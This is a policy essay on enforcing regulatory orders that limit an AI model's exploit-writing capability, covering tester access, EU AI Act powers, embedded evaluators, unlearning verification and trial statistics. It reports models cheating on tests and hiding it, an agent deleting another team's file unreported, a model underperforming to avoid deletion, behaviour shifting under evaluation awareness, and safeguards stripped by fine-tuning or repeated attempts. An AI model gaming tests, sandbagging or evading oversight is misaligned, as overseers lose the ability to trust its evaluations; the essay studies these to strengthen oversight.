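Withdrawing a model requires no new research, and the provider can usually keep an older model in service, as Anthropic did in June. Users then lose whatever the newer model did better, which may matter a lot to a programmer in the middle of a project and very little to someone who wants help with a letter.

This makes withdrawal useful as a fallback. An order could give the provider three months to meet the limit on exploits, with access restricted in the meantime, and require it to withdraw the model from the public if it misses the deadline. The provider could then hardly argue that the order was impossible to obey. It would also have a strong reason to find a method that works, and the regulator would not have to guess which method would.

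Destroying a model's weights also prevents anyone from stealing them, using them inside the company or quietly putting them back into service. To achieve this, the order would have to cover the versions developers save during training, copies held by cloud partners, and any models distilled from the original. Even then, a developer that kept its data and methods could train a similar model.

Destroying the model would also rule out treating it later, if someone finds a better way to separate exploits from repairs. For a hosted model that the provider can keep secure, withdrawal protects the public nearly as well, and the regulator can reverse it. Destruction makes sense mainly when the provider has already lost control of its security, or is going out of business and has nobody to guard the weights.

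## What access the people checking compliance need

In the exploit example, the provider could meet the limit by putting a classifier in front of the model or by removing the skill from the weights. Anyone with an account can test the classifier, but testers can't check a claim of removal that way, because a model that refuses to write exploits looks much the same in a chat window as one that can no longer write them.

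### What each kind of access shows

Testers with ordinary accounts can find out what the public can get from a model. The Reuters reporters who tested Grok needed nothing more. Testers can also ask the model to repair code and count how many harmless requests the classifier blocks. They should use accounts that the provider can't trace to them, because otherwise it could apply stricter filters to only those accounts. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed its diesel cars to cut emissions only during official tests.

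If the provider turns off its classifiers and supplies a version without refusal training, testers can see how much the safeguards were blocking. A high score on the exploit test would mean the model still has the capability, but a low score is harder to interpret, since unlearning can disrupt a skill that a little more training restores.

Testers therefore need to train a copy of the model on examples of exploits and see whether it learns faster than a reference model that never had the skill. The provider can run this training on its own servers without handing over any files. But the provider would then control which training methods the testers can use, and the test would not work if its service screened out dangerous training examples.

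Testers with access to the weights can try any method that a thief with a stolen copy could try. They can also study the model's activations to see whether it still distinguishes exploitable code from safe code. If it does, that is weak evidence on its own that the dangerous capability remains, because a model needs the same distinction to repair code. Access to the provider's servers lets testers confirm that the version they examined is the one customers are using.

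Testers also need access to the model as it was before the change. Suppose they get working exploits from the changed model for 7 of the 100 vulnerabilities. If the same team got 70 from the old version, the change made a big difference. If it got only 9, the team may lack skill at getting exploits from a model. The order also requires the model to keep 90 percent of its repair skill, which nobody can measure without the old version's score.

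Training data and logs show what the provider and its customers did. Testers can search the data for material the provider said it had removed, although its absence doesn't prove that the skill is gone, as Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. Logs matter most when an order covers a behavior, because a model that attacks another computer once in 100,000 tasks may never do so during a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that a model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Logs contain customers' private conversations, so testers should normally get a sample with names and other identifying details removed.

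| Remedy | Access needed | What testers do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Public accounts | Try to get exploits, and count the harmless requests it blocks |
| Refusal training | Public accounts for a hosted model; the weights for an open-weight model | Try to get past the refusals, or train them away |
| Restricted access | Public accounts and customer records | Try to sign up without the right credentials, and check who got approval |
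| Unlearning | Both versions with safeguards off, and the ability to train copies further | See how cheaply the skill comes back |
| Retraining on filtered data | The same, plus the training data | Also search for material that should be missing |
| Withdrawal | Public accounts and server records | Confirm that nobody outside the company can still use the model |
| Destruction | Storage and backup records, and interviews with staff | Look for surviving copies; no search can prove that there are none |

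The access a regulator needs therefore depends on what the provider says it has done. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers, suggests organizing audits this way in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), with evaluators trying to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. In the exploit example, a provider would not have to share its weights if it claimed only to have blocked exploit writing, but it would have to let testers train a copy of the model if it claimed to have removed the skill.

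### Access under the EU AI Act

Article 92 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission can do this to check whether a provider is meeting its obligations, if the documents it has obtained don't settle the matter. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an API (a way for software to send requests to a model) or by other technical means, "including source code".

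The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), have been in force since August 10, 2026. They let the Commission request access to a model's weights, which the article doesn't mention, as well as its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The access may also let evaluators inspect and modify the system's state while they use it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation.

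The provider may not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation, so it probably could not insist on keeping its classifier on while testers measured what the model can do without it. The Commission can set a minimum speed for the service, which matters when a test takes thousands of attempts. It can also require the provider to stop logging the evaluators' activity, because the provider could otherwise read their prompts and adjust its classifier to block exactly those.

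The rules do not specifically mention training data or earlier versions of a model. The Commission could probably get both by asking for employee-level access, and it can demand documents under Article 91. But a provider might argue that the version before a change is a different model, so the Commission should name both versions in its request.

The access rules seem to have changed little between the draft and the adopted text. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft that already covered weights, source code, hosting infrastructure and internal access. Under the adopted version, the Commission's decision must also specify tools and a time limit, neither of which Digital Watch mentions in its account of the draft. The time limit adds little, since Article 92 already requires the Commission to set a deadline.

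The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access. In urgent cases, it can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act.

So far, the Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 to demand access to a model. Before doing so, it can hold a structured dialogue with the provider, as it can under Article 93. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, which may limit the Commission more than any gap in its legal powers.

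### What evaluators get from Anthropic and OpenAI

Most outside evaluators have no legal right of access, so they depend on what companies offer. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government safety institute for testing.

A month later the company went much further with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic") that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI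 Tools* (2026), the company provides equipment and a workspace, and it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR still publishes its own conclusions, unlike CAISI in the Fable 5 case.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the terms of its six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI runs only internally. They can also read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior, and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs.

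Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also had to approve the individual staff members. Transluce can publicly list the access it asked for and did not get, which makes a refusal embarrassing for OpenAI. Transluce controls what its report says, although OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. The report may not include results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version.

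Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety measures. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a model had relearned a skill and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo would need to find other evidence or report that OpenAI had declined.

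METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to monitoring records and versions of the model saved during the run. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access, like Anthropic's, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

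These assessors mostly study behavior, such as whether models deceive people, and none is checking whether a company has removed a capability. Still, METR's access to saved versions and test transcripts is close to what a regulator would need to check compliance with an order against a behavior. For an order against exploit writing, testers would also need the ability to train a copy of the model and a say in whether their access was sufficient.

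### What METR saw and the public did not

METR has reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, with very different access for each. The first part concerned misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before it introduced employee-like access. It had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

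Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They learned this by reading a document, without using a model, and a regulator can get documents far more easily than weights, so it should probably ask for documents first.

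The other part concerned the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. This time METR had the private report and much other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of Anthropic's report. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

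METR could publish its main conclusions but little of the evidence for them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had not redacted the October review, so the evaluators with deeper access could show the public less of their evidence. This is awkward but not very surprising, because evaluators who see more confidential information have more that they can't publish.

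Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, 2026, because the missing information could help other AI developers move faster. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

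Byrne is right that withholding information from a publication is different from withholding it from a public body. A company may reasonably worry about leaks from a parliamentary committee. But a regulator enforcing an order has to see the full evidence, because otherwise the company can decide what the regulator knows about its compliance.

### Secrets, stolen weights and friendly auditors

Providers object that outside testers could expose their trade secrets. Anthropic gives computing power and training methods as examples of information it can't publish. Evaluators already have ways to handle such material. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

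The EU rules protect business secrets too, but they require companies to justify their claims of secrecy. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can require a provider to justify each proposed redaction and describe in general terms what it covers. If the provider doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. It can also overrule an objection and disclose the information after giving its reasons.

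The problem should be smaller for the exploit order than it was for METR's study of research speed. The exploit test's main result is a number, such as working exploits for 7 of 100 vulnerabilities, and publishing it reveals almost nothing about how the provider trains its models. The regulator also needs to keep the test vulnerabilities secret, because a provider that knew them could prepare the model for them.

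Theft of the weights is a more serious worry, since a thief would get the capability without any safeguards. Every extra copy adds a place they could be stolen from, so the weights should normally stay with the provider. Testers can work at a secure site on the provider's premises, using computers with no internet connection, and take away only their results. Keeping the computers offline also protects outside systems, which a model with its safeguards off could attack during a test, as OpenAI's agent did with Hugging Face. These precautions matter little for an open-weight model that is already public.

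The power to switch off logging makes theft harder to detect. A sensible compromise would be to stop the provider from recording the testers' questions and the model's answers, but let it record any attempt to copy files off the site.

Critics also doubt that evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with people from AI labs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority and a bank can't make them leave.

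Social ties between evaluators and AI companies are hard to avoid, since most people who know how to test these models have worked with the companies that build them. The European Commission's rules require it to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The Commission doesn't have to disqualify every expert with such a contract, and doing so would probably exclude many of the best evaluators. Experts must also declare their interests, and the provider can object to the choice of expert.

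Gyges's point about revocable access is stronger, and an order would largely solve that problem by making access a legal duty. Money is a separate concern. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which helps, but an unpaid evaluator may still want to be invited back. It would be better for the regulator to choose and pay the testers and recover the cost through a fee on providers. The European Central Bank already charges the banks it supervises such a fee. However, a government can cut the budget or choose testers who will tell it what it wants to hear. Publishing the results would make both harder to hide.

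### An access clause for the exploit example

The clause below would accompany the limit of 10 exploits in 100. It assumes a hosted model, and the numbers are again only illustrations.

> The regulator appoints and pays the testers, who may open ordinary accounts with the provider without identifying themselves. Within 14 days of a request, the provider must give the testers the model as it was before the change and as it is now, with all classifiers off. It must keep the earlier version until the regulator closes the case. If the provider claims to have removed the capability from the weights, it must also let the testers inspect the weights of both versions and train copies of them by any method they choose. If it claims to have filtered the training data, it must let them search that data. This work takes place at a secure site with no internet connection, and the weights stay there. The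 provider may record attempts to copy files, but not the testers' prompts, training examples or results. The testers must let the provider confirm that the model they examined is the one it offers to the public, and they may inspect its servers to check this themselves. The regulator receives the full report. The provider has ten days to propose redacting trade secrets, and the testers may propose redacting details that would help an attacker. The regulator decides on both. The published version must always include the number of working exploits, the repair score, the level of access the testers had, and any access the provider refused.

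## How to test whether the capability is gone

Even testers with all the access they need must decide what would prove that a model has lost a capability. Computer scientists have precisely defined a related task, deleting data from a trained model. That definition does not work for a capability such as writing exploits, but testers can still apply its main idea by comparing the treated model with one that never had the capability.

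### The formal definition of unlearning

When a developer must delete some of a model's training records, unlearning succeeds under the definition if nobody could reliably tell the resulting model from one retrained on the remaining data.

Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The definition therefore compares probabilities. Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, set out a common version called (ε,δ)-unlearning. In slightly simplified form, both of these lines must hold for every group of possible models, O:

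> P(the unlearned model is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(the retrained model is in O) + δ
>
> P(the retrained model is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(the unlearned model is in O) + δ

P stands for probability, and e is the constant 2.718. O could be, for example, all the models that complete a certain person's phone number when given its first half. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so the unlearned model can be at most about 10.5 percent more likely than a retrained one to complete the number. If ε is 3, it can be about 20 times as likely, which is a very weak guarantee. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, typically around one in 100,000.

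Suppose one retrained model in a hundred would complete the phone number by luck. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.00001, the unlearned model's chance of completing it can be at most about 1.1 percent. The second line covers the opposite case, in which the unlearned model produces the number so rarely that its absence reveals the deletion.

In Chourasia and Shah's version, the comparison applies only to what the developer releases, which might be the weights or just the model's answers. The developer of a hosted model could therefore satisfy the definition even if the data were still in the weights.

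Chourasia and Shah think the definition is flawed even for data. In their toy example, the "model" is just the sum of the numbers in a database. One database contains −2, −1 and 2, and another contains −2, 1 and 2. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does. The first database's sum goes from −1 to 2, and the second's from 1 to −2. The developer has recalculated perfectly both times, but someone who knows how people react to the sum can tell from the new sum alone whether a deleted number was −1 or 1.

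The definition also rejects some deletions that work. A developer that always handed out an untrained model would reveal nothing about anyone's data, but that model would not resemble a retrained one. Likewise, if a provider has removed a model's ability to write exploits, a regulator has no reason to care whether the result resembles a retrained model.

### Why it does not fit a capability

The definition requires a list of records to delete, and nobody can compile one for the ability to write exploits. Bogen and colleagues see no obvious way to turn an aim as open-ended as removing that ability into a task an algorithm can carry out.

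A regulator could still choose a list of data to remove, such as all the security data in a training set. Moonshot did roughly this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The version trained without that data meets the definition for the data Moonshot cut, with ε and δ both at zero, because it is the retrained model, but it still solved 81 percent of the exploit tasks.

Testers also cannot check the definition on a single finished model, because it describes probabilities over many training runs. Researchers instead prove that an algorithm satisfies the definition. As Bogen and colleagues note, these proofs rest on specific theoretical assumptions, and researchers developed nearly all the methods for models that classify things rather than models that generate text.

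### What a verdict has to keep apart

Gulati and Wunder (2026) examined a more practical test in *Deletion You Can Check*. They further trained two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 records, either summaries of scientific papers or passages from books. Then they treated 200 of the records as deleted. They could also repeat the further training without those 200, which gave them a true reference.

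Researchers often check a deletion by testing whether an attacker can still tell the deleted records from records that weren't used in training. They score the attacker's success from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and commonly take a score near 0.5 as evidence that the deletion worked.

On the paper summaries, the retrained models scored about 0.47, close to guessing, as they should. On the books they scored 0.12 and 0.26, so even a perfect deletion would have failed this test. The "unseen" books came from a different collection, and the low scores seem to reflect the difference between the collections. When Gulati and Wunder used unseen books from the same collection for one of the models, its score rose from 0.26 to 0.52.

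They then tried three unlearning methods on the summaries with the Llama model, where the test worked. To pass, a treated model had to meet all of these conditions at once:

- The attacker does little better or worse than guessing.
- The model's performance on the deleted records moves at least half as far as retraining would move it, and its performance on the other records hardly changes.
- The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rises by no more than 10 percent on text it should still handle well.

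None of the tested configurations passed, though some looked excellent on the attacker's score alone. In one series of tests, one method scored near 0.5 at four of the seven strengths, but perplexity on the retained records rose at least twelvefold because the method had severely damaged those models instead of removing the influence of 200 records.

This was a small study of deleted records, and Gulati and Wunder do not claim that the three methods always fail. Their list of six questions that a verdict must keep separate is still useful for the exploit example:

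| Question about deleted records | Equivalent question about exploit writing |
|---|---|
| Can anyone tell the deleted records from ones the model never saw? | Does the model write more exploits than a reference model that never had the skill? |
| Does comparing the versions before and after show which records the developer deleted? | Could someone with both versions work out what the developer took out? |
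| Did the model change on the deleted records much more than on the others? | Did the exploit score fall much more than other scores? |
| Does the model still work well? | Does it still repair code? |
| How good is the method of detection? | How good are the testers at getting exploits from a model known to write them? |
| What access does the method need? | Did the testers have public accounts, both versions or the weights? |

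A model that has become worse at everything will also write fewer exploits, so a low exploit score means little without the repair score.

### Comparing with a reference model

A regulator should check the test itself, as Gulati and Wunder do. Before judging the treated model, the testers should run the exploit test on the original version, to check their own ability, and on a reference model believed to lack the skill. If the reference model does well, either the test is too easy or the model has the skill. Ideally, the testers would not know which model they were testing.

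A good reference model is hard to find. Gulati and Wunder could retrain theirs in 150 short steps, but nobody will retrain a leading model just to calibrate a test. The reference should be about as good at ordinary programming as the treated model, because a model that programs better also learns to write exploits faster. Opus 4.6, for example, would be a poor reference for Mythos Preview because it was weaker in general. An older model from the same provider may still be the best choice. The regulator could add a second reference, such as a smaller model trained on filtered data, and treat the result as inconclusive if the two lead to different verdicts.

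The test vulnerabilities must be secret. BrowseComp is a public test of how well models find obscure information on the web, and its answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and code repositories. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized the test and decrypted its answers. The security startup Gray Swan publishes AI models' results on its safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but withholds the test items to keep them out of training data.

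Regulators shouldn't keep real vulnerabilities secret for long, because people who use the software would stay exposed. Regulators could instead plant new flaws in copies of real programs, or use flaws that the maintainers have fixed but not yet described in public.

Models also cheat on tests of this kind. The Decoder reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models hacking tasks that required finding a hidden string of text. Each model completed 475 runs, and the share of runs in which it tried to break the rules ranged from 7.8 percent (Mythos Preview) to 14.1 percent (GPT-5.4).

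*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of 22 models for the security company Dreadnode, found more cheating. On average the models passed 41.5 percent of tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's files. Strict instructions and a threat of automatic failure reduced the cheating a lot, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

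Cheating in an exploit test makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A provider that failed by three exploits would want to know how the model obtained them, so testers need to read the records of successful runs and discount those where the model cheated. Asking the model is not enough, because AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

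Cutting off the internet prevents much of the cheating but makes the test less realistic, since attackers have the internet. For this reason, AISI used to give agents internet access in some tests. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents had used the access to act against real people during a test, and it paused its riskiest tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it has since restricted internet access, started monitoring tests in real time, reconsidered how it designs them, and resumed most of its testing. For the exploit order, an offline copy of manuals and programming references would give the model most of what it needs for an honest attempt.

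### How much returns after further training

A low test score right after a removal attempt does not show that the capability is gone from the weights. In the study by Roland and colleagues, brief further training reversed most of the effect of unlearning.

Some newer methods hold up much better than cheap changes to a finished model, but they cost much more because they involve training most or all of the model again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models without texts on biological threats. Those models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, roughly the length of 2,500 novels. That was more than ten times the resistance achieved by existing methods applied to finished models. Lee, Foote and colleagues found that distillation also held up well, though only in small models.

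These studies measured knowledge of a subject or simple skills. They do not show how quickly a leading model would relearn to write exploits, so a regulator would have to measure this directly.

To test whether the capability is gone, testers could train the treated model and the reference model on the same examples with the same amount of computing. They would then run the exploit test on both again to see whether the treated model improves much faster. The regulator has to fix the amount of training in advance, because both models would learn to write exploits with enough training. It could base that amount on what a criminal group could afford.

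The comparison can be unfair to a provider that successfully removed the capability. A model that can still repair code can recognize flaws, which should help it learn to exploit them. If the reference model is bad at repair, the treated model will appear to have retained knowledge of exploits, when its advantage comes partly from a lawful skill. The regulator should therefore choose a reference model that repairs code about as well as the treated model, if one exists.

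### How many trials are enough

If testers try 300 times and never succeed, the true success rate could still be almost 1 percent. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the value of p that would make such a run of failures only 5 percent likely:

> (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

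If testers try to elicit the behavior 300 times and fail every time, they can say that its rate is probably below about 1 percent. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a limit of 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 failed attempts in a row, and a limit of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000.

The same arithmetic shows how easily a determined attacker can get past a filter by trying repeatedly. If a filter misses 1 percent of attempts, it has about a 50 percent chance of stopping 69 in a row. After 299 attempts, the attacker has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Fable 5's new classifier blocks over 99 percent of attempts with the technique that Amazon's researchers found, but a patient attacker would still have reasonable odds of getting through if each attempt were independent.

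Real attempts to break a model's safeguards are not independent. In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent AI models 5.7 million messages trying to break their safeguards, and about 2.8 percent of the messages worked. If every message had been equally likely to work, almost anyone who sent 200 would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did. Some people are far better at breaking safeguards than others, so a regulator should hire testers who resemble the best attackers. A provider can also limit an attacker's attempts by closing the account after a few suspicious requests.

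The exploit clause allows 20 attempts at each of 100 vulnerabilities. If a model can exploit a particular vulnerability once in 50 attempts on average, testers will see no success in 20 attempts about two times out of three, and the result will count in the provider's favor. More attempts would catch more of these cases but would cost more.

A model can also pass because the test set happened to be hard. With a limit of ten exploits, a model that could exploit 15 percent of all similar vulnerabilities would pass about one time in ten. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 10 percent, the regulator would have to allow no more than 4 exploits out of 100. But then a model with a true rate of only 3 percent would fail almost one time in five. A larger test set reduces both errors. If that isn't possible, the regulator has to choose which error is worse, and it should write that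 choice into the order before anyone sees a result.

### Measuring a behavior

Gray Swan measures how often models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which it calls reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

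The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The rates in the table come from Gray Swan's own page and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors").

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
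| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These differences are encouraging for a regulator. The best models cheat far less than the worst, so a provider with a high cheating rate could hardly argue that nobody knows how to do better. An order could, for instance, cap cheating at 5 percent, a limit several models on the market would already meet.

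Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, though, so it can hide a serious problem. A model would score 8.0 percent if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. If one of those two involved breaking into another company's computers, the model should not pass. An order against a behavior should therefore limit how often it occurs in each important situation as well as on average.

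### What test awareness does to a pass

A behavior test is useful only if the model would act the same way in real use. This is becoming harder to assume, because models often notice that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

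A model that considers whether it is being tested may dismiss the idea, or may behave no differently. But a clean result is much weaker evidence if the model often wonders about this. Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never misbehaves. If it wondered about a test in 96 percent of the runs, only 12 runs show how it behaves when it isn't wondering about a test. Twelve clean runs rule out only misbehavior rates above about 22 percent.

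Testers can't just discard the runs in which the model mentions a test, because models often notice a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites British government tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Both figures were worse than the previous model's.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), by Apollo Research's chief executive, describes experiments in which models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of the test, and less when researchers added it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described there as very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate in one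 environment fell from 34 to 7 percent when it was told that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, however, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was about made a large one. Its results improved if the description was right and got worse if it was wrong.

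These findings may be more consistent than they seem. The sentence peralice added revealed that the test measured behavior, not just that a test was taking place. A model can adjust its behavior if it can tell what the testers are looking for. If it infers the wrong purpose, it may do badly for reasons unrelated to safety.

A pass may therefore reflect only how the model acts when it suspects a regulator is testing it. Under a 10 percent limit on misbehavior, Fable 5.2 would have passed in peralice's environment with the extra sentence and failed without it. A model that behaved this way and noticed 96 percent of tests would pass with a measured rate of about 8 percent, even though it misbehaved 34 percent of the time when it did not notice the test.

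Developers do not always publish enough to correct for this. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, in which awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43 percent of the audit records. cheema complains that the report gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior.

A regulator could ask testers to measure how much hints about a test's purpose change the model's behavior. Testers would run the same scenarios with and without the hints and compare the results with logs of similar real tasks, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the rates of dangerous behavior differ, the regulator should use the highest. This still won't catch a behavior that is rare in real use and that the model suppresses in every test.

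A capability test can also be unreliable if the model recognizes it and does badly on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, without any instruction to preserve itself. A model under an exploit order would have a similar reason to hide its skill if it understood that a high score would lead to further treatment. The further-training test offers some protection, because a model that can already write exploits should need very little training to start showing it.

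### A protocol for the exploit order

The protocol below applies the exploit clause. The conditions are illustrative, and the last column gives invented results for a provider that claims to have removed the skill from the weights. Except in the repair test, each score is the number of vulnerabilities, out of 100, for which the testers got a working exploit.

| Check | What the testers do | Condition | Result |
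|---|---|---|---|
| Skill of the testers | Test the original version with safeguards off | At least 50 | 70 |
| Soundness of the test | Test the reference model with safeguards off | At most 10 | 5 |
| Public use | Test the treated model through ordinary accounts | At most 10 | 2 |
| Skill in the weights | Test the treated model with safeguards off | At most 10 | 7 |
| Further training | Train the treated and reference models on the same examples with the same budget, then test both on 100 new vulnerabilities | The treated model scores at most 10 more than the reference | 52, against 18 for the reference |
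| Code repair | Give the treated model, through ordinary accounts, 100 flaws that the original has already tried to repair | It repairs at least 90 percent of the flaws that the original repaired | 74 of 80 |

If the testers or the test fail their own check, the regulator reaches no verdict and starts again with a new team or new vulnerabilities. A provider that claims only to have blocked exploit writing has to pass the checks on public use and code repair, while one that claims to have removed the skill has to pass every check.

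The same version of the model has to meet every condition, as in Gulati and Wunder's study. Otherwise a provider could submit one version that writes no exploits and another that repairs code well. A version that writes too many exploits fails even if its repair score is very good.

The repair test uses ordinary accounts because a classifier can block legitimate repair work even when the skill is still in the weights, and customers lose out whether the skill is blocked or removed. The regulator might also set a separate limit for other programming work, so that the provider doesn't protect code repair at the expense of everything else.

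The margin of ten in the further-training check allows for chance. Even if both models could exploit 20 percent of such flaws, the treated model would exploit over ten more than the other in about 3 percent of tests. The clause allows up to $2,000 of computing per vulnerability, so the six rounds of exploit tests would cost at most $1.2 million, plus the cost of the further training. That is a lot for a regulator, but little compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

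The provider in the table passes five of the six checks, but its claim to have removed the capability still fails. The treated and reference models had almost the same score before the further training. Afterwards, the treated model wrote nearly three times as many exploits as the reference model, so most of the skill was probably still in its weights. The provider complies with the exploit clause as long as the model is hosted and the public cannot train it further, because the public can get only 2 exploits out of 100 and the model still repairs code. Publishing the weights would have broken the clause, because anyone could then have trained the model further, as the testers did.

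## Keeping an order in force: updates, copies, penalties and release

The provider in that example could stop complying a week after the test without meaning to. The testers examined one version of the model, with the tools and classifiers it had that day, and providers often change all of these.

### Changes that need a new test

The most obvious risk is a new version of the model. An update that trains a model further on ordinary coding can also make it better at exploits. This probably happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

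Another risk is fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further for their own purposes. If the provider offered fine-tuning to everyone, customers could restore most of the skill, as the testers did in the invented results. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have already fine-tuned many open-weight models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks.

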